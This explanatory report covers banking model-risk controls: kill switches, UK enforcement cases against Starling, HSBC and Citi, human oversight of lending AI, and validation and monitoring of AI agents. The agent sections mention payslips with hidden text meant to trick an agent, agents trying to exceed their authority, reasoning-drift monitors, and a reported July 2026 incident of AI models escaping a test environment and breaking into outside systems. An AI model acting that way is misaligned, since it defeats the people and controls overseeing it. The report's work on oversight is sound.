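Hard blocks suit lending because they don't depend on knowing whether the model is right. Suppose the live system supplies annual income where the loan model expects monthly income. Every applicant appears to earn twelve times as much, and approvals jump. If the bank normally approves about 65 of 140 applications a day, chance would almost never produce 90. A block at 90 would catch the fault on the first day, a year before the borrowers default. As in RTS 6, the system should stay off until a named person has found the cause.

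Knight's experience also suggests connecting each limit to the system that makes the decisions and writing down in advance who may stop a model and when.

Speed matters much less for lending models than for trading controls. In an earlier example, a shift in borrowers' behaviour caused one extra default per 100 loans, or 20 a month. If each default costs the bank $5,000, it loses $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would take almost 400 years to lose what Knight lost in 45 minutes. A person therefore has time to investigate such a fault before the system does anything drastic. Automatic action is easier to justify for sudden, mechanical faults, such as the wrong income figures, and for payment fraud, where losses can mount within hours.

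The system must also be able to observe whatever triggers a stop. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch that responds to internal signs of low confidence instead of the model's reported confidence. This could catch applications unlike anything in the training data, but not pure concept drift, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

Stopping a model does more harm to a bank's customers than to a trading firm's. A trading firm that goes offline mostly hurts itself, and its customers can usually send their orders elsewhere. If the bank stops its loan model, 140 applicants a day have to wait for loan officers, and some of them need the money for an urgent repair. Stopping a payment-fraud model is worse, because the bank must then either let every payment through or block genuine ones. A simple fallback, such as blocking only large payments to new recipients, is usually better than either.

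The bank can also stop only the part of the model that has failed. If only the data on self-employed applicants are wrong, their cases can go to staff while everyone else gets a normal decision.

Insurers can also stop a model for some types of decision and not others. When a claims model looks unreliable, an insurer can let it keep approving small claims, up to a preset daily total, and send every claim it would reject to a claims handler, so that policyholders don't lose valid claims because of the model's errors. Some invalid claims will be paid, but the daily total limits their cost.

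## What happens when the automated control fails or its warnings are ignored?

Three UK enforcement cases show in detail how automated controls can fail and how people can miss the warnings these controls produce. None of the cases involved a machine-learning model. They can't show how often automated controls fail, because regulators publish notices about failures and not about controls that worked. But a self-regulating loan model would depend on the same things that failed in these cases, including thresholds, data feeds and people who read alerts.

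### Starling: a filter that found almost nothing

Starling, an app-based UK bank, uses software to compare customers' details with a government list of people under financial sanctions and alert staff to possible matches. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank, a wrong setting dating from July 2017 limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residency. Only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list (1.3%) fell into that group.

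The fault lasted five and a half years, partly because a lack of alerts can also mean that a bank has no sanctioned customers. From July 2022 to the end of January 2023, the software produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. Starling kept no reports on alert numbers, so nobody noticed until second-line staff reviewed the whole screening process. After correcting the setting, the bank screened 3.5 million customers in two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts. Most were presumably false matches, but at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

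People at Starling could have known earlier, because the FCA wrote to the bank in March 2021 that it was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have UK links. Starling had promised broader screening in its own policy. It had accepted the risk of missing anyone else and gave little explanation.

A test with a fictitious customer would almost certainly have caught the fault on the first day. If a tester had drawn the customer's name at random from the list, the software would have had a 98.7% chance of missing it. A tester who instead picked a well-known British name might have received an alert and concluded that everything worked. An alarm for too few alerts would also have helped, but perhaps only in 2022, because Starling had about 43,000 customers in 2017 and a month with few alerts would have seemed normal.

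The FCA's £29 million fine against Starling also covered 54,359 accounts that the bank opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to take any more. Nobody had told the engineers who changed the bank's systems about this restriction. In 2023 Starling introduced daily automated checks for breaches, and breaches fell sharply, though the bank didn't report a month without any until April 2024. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

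### HSBC: thresholds that customers could hardly reach

HSBC's monitoring system checked about 270 million UK transactions a month for signs of money laundering. It used scenarios (rules describing suspicious behaviour) and thresholds that determined when a scenario raised an alert. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021), which fined the bank £63.9 million, describes faults in both.

From 2002 to 2016 the system ran the same six scenarios, although HSBC's manual had called for annual reviews since 2010. None of the six checked for repeated payments in round amounts or compared a customer's activity with what the bank expected. In April 2010 a construction company director with an expected income of £1,500 a month received 16 round-number payments totalling £120,000 in one day, and the system raised no alert. The customer later pleaded guilty to tax fraud.

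HSBC added 15 scenarios in 2016 and compared them with about 17,000 suspicious activity reports it had filed the previous year. The scenarios covered 88% of the reports, but at the chosen thresholds would have identified only about 10%. Staff had set some 16,000 thresholds in a week. Under one of them, a group of low-risk customers who typically spent £19,322 a month would have had to spend more than £153 million a month to trigger an alert. An inventory would have listed the scenario with that threshold as an active control.

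Until 2016 HSBC also had suppression rules, which discarded alerts that seemed unlikely to matter. By 2015 they were removing 67% of all UK alerts before anyone saw them. In 2011 the bank found that one rule was discarding every alert on retail accounts in Wales, and staff couldn't find out why the rule had been written. They reviewed the 89,000 discarded alerts and filed 1,780 reports, or one for every 50 alerts.

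HSBC's mistake was to trust its rules without sampling the alerts they discarded. Discarding alerts wasn't unreasonable in itself. When the bank later reviewed 100,000 of the 4.4 million alerts it had suppressed since 2008, it filed only 68 reports. But checking 200 random alerts from each rule would have given it about a 98% chance of finding at least one reportable case among the alerts from Wales. Counting alerts by region would have taken even less work.

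The thresholds needed a similar check, which banks call below-the-line testing. Staff review transactions that did not trigger an alert to see whether any should have. HSBC tested the alerts that its new thresholds produced, but not the transactions they let through. It could also have tested the system with an invented account that suddenly spent 100 times its usual amount. The missing alert would have exposed the £153 million threshold immediately.

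### Citi: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citi's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the firm traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Value |
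|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks on individual shares | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the system that executes trades | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trader did check the order. One field on the screen normally showed the order's total value, but the field's price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

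A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft warnings, which a trader could override all at once. The warning about the total value read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining $196 billion.

The trader was a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve an action before it happens. Citi also had people "on the loop", who watch and can intervene. The team that usually monitored these trades had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but didn't escalate them. When share prices fell, it phoned other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and the team sent its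 first email 20 minutes after the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

Citi lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, fined Citi a total of £61.6 million.

The automatic controls did much better than the people. Hard blocks and suspensions stopped most of the order, and the trading algorithm spread the rest over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel. But London had no hard block on the total value. Citi's New York desk had had one since 2013, and in 2022 it rejected any basket above $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the whole order. It would also have to reject any basket it couldn't value, because the soft warning on the total failed for lack of data.

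Citi had also weakened a control that suspends trading in a share when its price moves too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. An expiry date would have forced a review.

### Too many alerts

Traders at Citi had learned to ignore the pop-up warning. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an earlier incident, in November 2020, when a trader on the same desk closed a warning about a real problem. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of issues with market data and price limits. Three months before the incident, Citi's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

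Anti-money-laundering teams face the same problem on a larger scale. Software flags transactions, and people decide which ones are suspicious. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), replacing the usual rules with machine learning is still mostly an aspiration. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites an estimate that 95% of automatic alerts are false positives. If that is right, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be correct 95% of the time, and a manager who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

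HSBC struggled to review such volumes promptly. Its new thresholds produced about 319,000 alerts a month, and the bank employed some 650 people to help review them. If those people had handled every alert, each would have had about 23 per working day. One scenario's alerts could include transactions as small as £25, and nearly 35% of those alerts took more than 90 days to review. Another group of about 72,000 alerts went unreviewed for over a year.

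HSBC's figures suggest that a bank can reduce alerts without missing more criminals. When it finally tuned the thresholds, alerts fell by 48%, but the system still flagged about as many customers, including many whom the old thresholds had missed. The old settings had produced repeated alerts about some customers.

A better detector can also help without reducing the number of alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a live system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. The existing rules produced 211 alerts a month, of which 61% were useful, while the system produced 302, of which 89% were useful. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and wasted ones fell from about 82 to 33.

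These figures don't show how many mules both systems missed. The old rules were also far more accurate than the 95% estimate suggests, so a bank with a worse starting point may get different results. A language model wrote explanations of the alerts for the analysts, and if those analysts also decided which alerts were useful, persuasive explanations could have raised the score.

### Do people correct a biased system?

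In lending, human oversight often means that a loan officer sees the model's recommendation and can reject it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this kind of oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

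The applicants were 528 real people who had already done an arithmetic task and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well at the task or repaid more. The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 chose without any help.
- 474 got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

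The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The warning made no difference to how closely participants followed the AI. Participants favoured women and Germans when choosing alone, but men and Germans when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

The participants used their own judgement with both systems. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept it uncritically. People overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. A bank that relies on loan officers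 to correct a biased model may therefore keep some of the model's bias and add some of the officers' own.

The experiment made it hard for participants to judge well, because they saw only six facts about each applicant and couldn't ask for more, whereas a loan officer can phone an applicant or read a letter from an employer. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The experiment doesn't contradict that, and it didn't test how people respond to alarms.

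The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough, and recommends continuous monitoring of the results and clear guidance on when to override the system. For the loan model, the bank could record the reason for every override and check a year later whether the borrowers officers approved against the model's advice have repaid. It should also compare override rates between groups.

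### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor may miss a fault because the people who built the model also built the monitor. If the loan model's developers believe that postcodes are harmless, they will probably leave them out of the fairness module too. If they set the drift thresholds so that last year's data raise no alarms, any fault that already existed last year will look normal. Every alarm also makes work for them, which gives them a reason to prefer loose thresholds.

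A second check is much less valuable if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose the developers' tests miss 10% of serious faults and the monitor also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, only 1% of serious faults get past both. But if the monitor misses half of the faults that the tests missed, 5% get past both.

One safeguard is to give the monitor a separate owner, who sets the thresholds and approves changes. Citi's experience shows why this matters. Its equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in their pricing system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, according to the PRA. The traders didn't know they needed approval. Software that rejected unapproved changes would have prevented this.

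Controls with different owners can still depend on the same data. In May 2022, missing market data caused both the field the trader checked and the warning about the total to fail. A monitor for the loan model should therefore use its own data source where possible. For example, it could compare the incomes that reach the model with those on a sample of applicants' payslips.

Firms can test whether a monitor works by planting faults for it to catch. In January 2021 Citi's staff asked to remove a duplicate check, and a software bug also disabled the control that blocked repeated orders. In May a program began sending about 600 orders a second for the same share, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first. Citi's monitoring staff saw nothing because the disabled control sent no alerts. A daily test order that the control was supposed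 to reject could have revealed the bug months earlier.

Such tests should follow a case through the whole chain, from the data feed to the person who reads the alert. The PRA criticised Citi for testing each system separately. Tests can also show roughly how much analysts miss, for example if a bank adds 20 realistic invented cases to their queue and they escalate only 12. Someone other than the monitor's builder should choose the faults to test, because a builder who overlooked a fault when designing the monitor will also leave it out of the tests.

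The bank can also validate the monitor as if it were a model, even if the monitor uses only fixed thresholds and so probably falls outside SR 26-2. HSBC's thresholds did as much damage as a bad statistical model could have. Reviewers should test the live system as well as read its documents. In 2022 outside reviewers found that Citi's annual check of its trading limits had missed a limit that staff had recorded incorrectly, and that Citi's inventory of controls left some out.

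If every monitor needs a validator, something must also check the validator. In practice, this chain of checks can end with questions a person can answer by looking, such as whether today's planted name produced an alert or how many alerts came from Wales. The monitor also has to be small enough to check. In 2011, outside reviewers counted more than 2.8 million threshold settings in HSBC's system and judged it almost impossible to test them all.

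### When many firms fail together

A bank with a well-tested monitor can still suffer a failure that hits its competitors at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine this risk for AI agents that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to their own tasks. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. Their basic argument also applies to lenders that buy a credit model from the same vendor.

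Suppose there are 20 lenders, and any credit model has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year:

| | 20 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lenders affected per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least five are affected | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 are affected | Practically zero | 5% |

A lender that looks only at its own risk sees no difference between the two columns, but borrowers are much better off with unrelated models because they can usually go to another lender. Adding more lenders that use the same model doesn't reduce the danger. Nagaraj and Lee express this as a lower bound on the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, that holds however many agents share the model.

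They also argue that monitoring can't lower this floor when the harm is irreversible. This result assumes that a review can't intercept an irreversible action, and their numbers are only illustrative. Citi's error fits the assumption fairly well, because the shares had been sold by the time anyone responded to an alert. A hard block would have acted before the sale. A faulty loan model, by contrast, does its damage over months, so monitoring can prevent most of the later loans even though it can't undo those already made.

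Firms can also act together without sharing a model. Suppose ten lenders use different models, but each system automatically lowers its cut-off from 8% to 5.4% when early missed payments rise by a fifth. If only one lender does this, the people it turns away can borrow elsewhere. If all ten do it in the same week, some borrowers who were counting on a new loan to repay an old one will miss payments. The indicator then rises further, which makes the tightening appear justified in each system's data. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that agents that respond to one another can develop a common risk without any shared shock.

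The main recommendation is to limit dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong. A bank has little reason to do this alone, since it would pay the full cost of using a less popular supplier while other firms got much of the benefit. Cheaper steps are possible. A vendor can release an update to two banks before the other 18, and each bank can buy its fallback model from a different supplier. Lenders can also require a person's approval before tightening limits in response to a market-wide signal. But models from different suppliers can fail together if they were all trained on the same credit bureau's records.

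## What changes when AI agents are the model under review, or the reviewer?

TD Bank uses an AI agent it built to prepare mortgage applications (American Banker, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*). The agent reads the purchase agreement, identity documents, account statements and proof of income, checks them for inconsistencies and writes a summary. This takes minutes, compared with about 15 hours for a person. A credit adjudicator still makes the decision. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial firms reported using agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

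Suppose a similar agent supplies the income figure that the bank's loan model uses to estimate the probability of default. SR 26-2 covers the loan model but not the agent, so the bank has to decide for itself how to review the agent.

### Why one validation says less about an agent

The loan model gives the same answer to the same application until the bank changes something. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) explain in *Recursive Governance* that a validator can't assume this of an agent, because its language model generates words partly at random. The agent can therefore take different steps each time it handles the same file.

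An AI agent might be asked to calculate annual income from an end-of-June payslip that shows monthly pay of $4,000 and $24,000 for the year to date. On most runs it multiplies the monthly figure by 12 and gets the correct answer, $48,000, but once in 50 runs it mistakes the year-to-date figure for the annual one. A validator who runs the file ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing the error. Errors are more likely in longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 90% of the time.

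The vendor can also replace the language model without the bank changing anything. Drawing on their experience of validating such systems for financial firms, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues warn in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) that a newer model may score higher on public tests but use tools less reliably or refuse different requests. They want banks to treat each replacement as a controlled change and to rerun cases the old system handled well, known failures and high-risk scenarios. The OCC also recognises in its framework for examiners that a single validation may not be enough for such systems, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

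Tools are another source of errors. TD has its agent use a calculator or spreadsheet for arithmetic because language models are unreliable at it, but the agent can still enter the wrong number. A fault in the tool itself can be hard to detect from conversations alone. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automated tester that looked only at conversations with customer-service agents. It caught an average of 28 of 32 faults planted in the agents' instructions but only 17 of 29 planted in their tools. Often the agent ignored the tool's wrong value and worked out the right one from the context. In a bank, that customer would get the right answer, but the faulty tool could still cause errors for other customers.

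Payzun and colleagues recommend checking the whole record of an agent's steps as well as its final answer. Validators can also replay a case with one component changed, such as the language model or the instructions, to find which component caused a failure.

### An inventory that can stop an agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj want the model inventory to control agents as well as list them. Their software scans each agent's configuration and records its language model and version, its tools, a digital fingerprint of its instructions, and the other agents it depends on. An agent can't run unless the inventory shows it as validated.

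Each agent gets a risk score:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact is scored from 1 to 10, and autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data and up to 5 for each tool that can do something irreversible, with a cap of 20. An agent that makes credit decisions alone, with impact 10, autonomy 5 and a tool score of 9.5, gets 30 for impact and autonomy combined and 3.8 for tools, a total of 33.8. Totals of 28.5 or more fall in the top tier, and totals below 15.2 fall in the lowest.

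A harmless search agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. Adding its tool points directly to impact × autonomy would give 32 and rank it near the top. But the abstract's claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier is too strong. In the paper's own example, an agent that reports capital figures scores 24 without its tools, which is the middle tier, and 29 with them, which is the top. The proof shows only that tools alone can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier.

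Human approval also lowers the score a lot. An agent like TD's, which prepares recommendations for a person who decides, would have an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 1. It could score at most 3 + 8 = 11, so it would always fall in the lowest tier, where validation checks only the overall distribution of outputs. But the trader who overrode Citi's warnings also had to approve the order, and Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University, told American Banker that people who check an AI system's work can get bored and miss things.

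### Passing a failure along the links

The inventory also records which agents use other agents' output. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw this as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its test, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

In the loan example, a document reader might pass figures to an income calculator, which passes a total to a summary writer. A separate identity checker also feeds the summary writer. If the document reader fails, the software blocks the calculator and the summary writer, but the identity checker keeps running. The software adds 15 points to an agent's risk score for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one, so the summary writer's score rises by 20. These points show staff how deep in the chain an agent sits, but don't affect which agents the software blocks.

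The rule needs a graph without loops, but agents often send work back to each other for correction. The researchers handle this by treating each round as a separate copy of the agent, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tested the design on a simulated inventory of 17 agents with 15 links. When they made a trade-execution agent fail, the software blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. The researchers prove that the rule guarantees this result, so the simulation shows that the code follows the rule, but not whether stopping all six agents was sensible. The rule stops an agent even if it takes only one unimportant field from a failed agent.

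The graph also contains only the links that developers declare. Two agents might share a document store that nobody listed, and an error could pass between them unseen.

Vendor updates could cause a much larger stoppage. When the language model behind an agent changes, the framework suspends the agent until it passes validation again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. If all 17 agents used the same vendor's model, one update would stop them all. Each top-tier agent would then need at least 500 new samples of its reasoning, and people would have to read at least 50 of those samples. A bank that adopted this rule would want its vendor contract to keep the old version available while the bank tests the new one.

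### Detecting a change in an agent's reasoning

An agent could keep approving 73% of applicants while its reasons for approving them changed, and the PSI on its outputs would stay near zero. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore monitor the reasoning the agent writes down before it acts.

Their method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software averages the embeddings of the validated runs to get a reference direction, which the researchers call the Golden Path. It then averages the latest 100 runs and measures the angle between the two averages:

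D = 1 − cos(angle)

D is 0 if the directions match. If D exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning. If D exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the software quarantines the agent and blocks everything downstream.

A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 validated runs into two halves and measure how far apart they are by chance. This makes the threshold too low. The chance variation between the halves is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but live monitoring compares 500 runs with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or 50% more. With this method, about 90% of unchanged top-tier agents triggered a review, although the target was 5%. The researchers fix this by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the validated runs, so that the test has the same noise as live monitoring.

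With the corrected threshold, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven changed ones, whose scores were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. This result is less impressive than it looks because Narayanan and Nagaraj generated the embeddings artificially instead of running a language model, and added a large shift to exactly the seven agents that had failed or been blocked. A real change might be much smaller, and an agent downstream of a failure might not change its reasoning at all.

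Averages also hide rare problems. If the agent began deciding 5 in 100 applications for an entirely unrelated reason, with wording as varied as before, D would rise by only about 0.001, while the threshold for top-tier agents was about 0.02. And the researchers acknowledge that the reasoning a language model writes down isn't always what produced its answer.

A simpler signal is the mix of actions an agent takes, such as approving, asking for another document or referring a case to staff. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulates a group of agents whose mix of harmless actions changes before they begin to take prohibited ones. A monitor that compared the whole mix with an expected one gave a median warning of 65 steps, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers,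 who work at Santander's AI lab, built that order of events into the simulation and don't claim that real agents behave this way.

### When every agent passes its own test

The same paper describes a failure that blocking individual agents wouldn't prevent, because none of them malfunctions. Suppose each agent lowers an applicant's estimated score by 0.2 times its uncertainty, and the cut-off for approval is 0.50. Two applicants both have an estimated score of 0.60, but the first has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 0.30, while the second has a short history and an uncertainty of 0.65. The agent approves the first with an adjusted score of 0.54 and declines the second with 0.47.

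In the simulation, all 200 agents passed a check that people with the same final score get the same decision, even as the gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41. The gap grew because the agents reacted to the same reports of losses by becoming more cautious. A monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious agents held it at 0.052.

A single ordinary scorecard with the same penalty would also produce a gap, so the example is partly about choosing the wrong check. The agents' shared reaction to losses makes it a multi-agent problem. The monitor also had an easier job than it would in a bank, because it could see the true gap without delay. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues didn't estimate what the restrictions would cost.

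### What to log for an agent that handles loan applications

All of these checks depend on records. Narayanan and Nagaraj list the fields they want for every run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions, and the tools it used with the values they returned. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues add information shared between agents and the occasions when an agent reaches the limits of its authority. For the loan agent, the combined log could look like this:

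| Record | Example | What it helps the bank find out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the language model, instructions and tools | The vendor's model version on 30 June | Whether results changed after an update |
| Documents the agent read | The payslip, including any hidden text | Whether a document contained instructions meant to trick the agent |
| Written reasoning | "Year-to-date pay covers six months" | How the agent explained its figure |
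| Tool calls, with values sent and returned | 4,000 × 12 = 48,000 | Whether the agent or the tool made the mistake |
| Messages between agents | The identity checker reports a match | Where an error entered the chain |
| Blocked or refused actions | An attempt to open another customer's file | Whether the agent is trying to exceed its authority |
| Human review | Who approved the file, how long they took and what they changed | Whether anyone really checked it |
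| Result | The income sent to the loan model | Which loans to recheck if the figure was wrong |

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose storing a fingerprint of the input. A fingerprint can prove that a payslip hasn't changed, but nobody can read the payslip from it, so the bank has to keep the document too. They suggest a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and note that banks typically keep such records for about seven years.

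An AI agent must not be able to edit the log of its own activity. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems. No bank has suffered such an incident, but several US banks have since moved passwords and activity records further out of their agents' reach, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They are also working on ways to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. Because shutting down an agent can halt a service, banks are testing backup procedures for loan processing and fraud detection.

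The agent is easier to monitor than the loan model in one respect. Staff can check the income it recorded against the payslip the same day, while the bank has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. If staff recheck 50 random files a week and the agent misreads one in 50, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks.

### Agents that build and review models

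Validation takes time, including the work of rechecking files and reading logs, so banks are also interested in using agents as reviewers. In a sponsored article, *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, describes how the bank first automated repeatable tasks such as gathering information and drafting reports. It was only starting to think about adding AI. A McKinsey associate partner said in the same article that many banks with traditional automation report 20–30% faster validation. McKinsey has also written that AI and agents could push the savings from automation "even higher", but gave no separate figure for what agents add.

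The most detailed attempt to build such reviewers comes from Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*. The researchers worked at the card company Discover and used public data. They set up two "crews" of agents, with a person assigning the tasks and correcting mistakes:

- The modelling crew had separate agents for extracting and exploring the data, preparing variables, choosing a method, training the model, evaluating it and writing the documentation.
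- The model-risk crew had agents that checked the documentation against a modelling guide, rebuilt the model to see whether the results matched, assessed its conceptual soundness and tested it on altered data.

Each crew also had a judge agent that reviewed the others' work and advised the person in charge.

The modelling crew did about as well as standard tools. On card transactions, its model caught 81.6% of frauds, compared with 70.4% for software that automatically chooses and tunes a model. The test data contained only about 100 frauds, so the difference was about 11 cases. On a set of 32,581 loans, the crew's model was right 93.4% of the time, the automatic software 92.9%, and a popular solution from the data-science site Kaggle 93.7%.

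The model-risk crew's results are harder to interpret. Its main test replaced numerical variables with random values, and accuracy on the loan data fell to 79.1%. Okpala and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may be vulnerable to changing data, but any model that relies on its inputs will do worse when they are randomized. About 78% of the loans belonged to the larger class, so the model with randomized inputs did barely better than one that assigned every loan to that class.

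On a third dataset, about credit card approvals, the model scored 99.9%, and the scrambling barely lowered its score. The researchers took this as evidence that it had learned the patterns well. An experienced validator would probably be suspicious, because nobody can predict repayment with 99.9% accuracy. One possible cause is leakage, where the inputs contain information about the answer. The researchers had counted each applicant's good and bad debts while preparing the data, and if those counts stayed among the inputs, the model could have derived the answer from them. The paper doesn't report that the crew raised this question.

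Leakage is a known problem with models that agents build. Okpala and colleagues found leakage in a Kaggle solution they had hoped to use for comparison. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that two other systems for generating models tend to reproduce leakage found in Kaggle solutions. A reviewing agent that learned from the same solutions might accept leakage as normal practice.

The two crews also weren't very independent. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the modelling crew's documentation and checked it for compliance against an AI-generated guide. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained the models and also rebuilt them for the model-risk crew. Ancira warns against this, comparing it to one analyst doing both first-line and second-line work. The judge agents don't fully solve the problem. Payzun and colleagues list known biases of language models as judges, including a preference for long answers, confident references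 and text from their own model family. Several judges can also agree on a wrong answer because they all miss the same error.

Okpala and colleagues checked every output by hand and found the results consistent and accurate. They didn't plant errors to see whether the model-risk crew would find them, or measure how much time the crew saved. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far less capable than current language models, so it is weak evidence of what a reviewing agent can or can't do today.

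### Giving an agent credit only for what it adds

An ordinary script can do much of the model-risk crew's work, such as rebuilding a model and comparing the results, without a language model. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) therefore argues in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that comparisons with manual review overstate the agents' contribution. If a bank digitises its records, writes automatic tests and adds an agent at the same time, the agent gets credit for improvements that the tests alone would have brought.

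The proposed remedy is to compare three set-ups. The first is the bank's current practice. The second is a deterministic workflow, in which fixed tests always give the same result on the same evidence and people make the decisions. The third is the same workflow plus one task for an agent. A fault counts as detected by the agent only if the deterministic workflow missed it. Any time the agent saves by explaining faults the workflow found is counted separately, as hours saved.

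Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an artificial credit scorecard to try out the scoring. Two were sound, and one of these contained harmless changes as decoys. The other four contained five faults between them:

- In one version, a wrong value for applicants who use most of their available credit cut their estimated default risk from 15.7% to 7.2%. That raised their score from 536 to 561, past the approval cut-off of 550. The fixed tests caught it.
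- In another, applicants who used exactly 80% of their credit went into the wrong band, and the test plan didn't cover that boundary. The fixed tests reported both faults. A check of decisions alone would have missed the wrong band, because the scorecard still declined these applicants.
- In a third, the developer's note called the calibration acceptable, but one group of borrowers had 45 defaults where the model expected 20. The fixed tests missed this.
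- In a fourth, a study of the district variable gave no evidence of how it affected different groups of applicants. The fixed tests missed this too.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripts that imitated different kinds of reviewer:

| Scripted reviewer | Cases right, out of 6 | Faults found, out of 5 | Faults found beyond the fixed tests, out of 2 | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the fixed tests reported | 4 | 3 | 0 | None |
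| Escalates every case | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms on 14 decoys |
| Believes the developer | 4 | 3 | 0 | Accepts all 3 false statements |
| Ideal answers | 6 | 5 | 2 | None |

The four flawed scripts look equally good on the usual scores, and a bank might think that each finds 60% of faults. The fixed tests had already found the three faults that make up that 60%. The new scoring shows that none of the four scripts detected any additional faults, and that three of them would have created extra work or endorsed false claims.

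After each round, the bank turns any finding that a fixed test could have caught into a new fixed test. Ahmadi Achachlouei did this with the calibration fault. The first script's score then rose from three of the five faults to four. The script hadn't changed, but the test report it repeats now included that fault. An agent that first finds such a fault gets separate credit, so that automating the check doesn't penalize the agent.

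An agent's credit therefore depends on the quality of the bank's fixed tests. The same agent could look valuable at a bank with poor tests and useless at one with thorough tests. Each result is right for that bank, but a vendor can't quote one bank's result to another.

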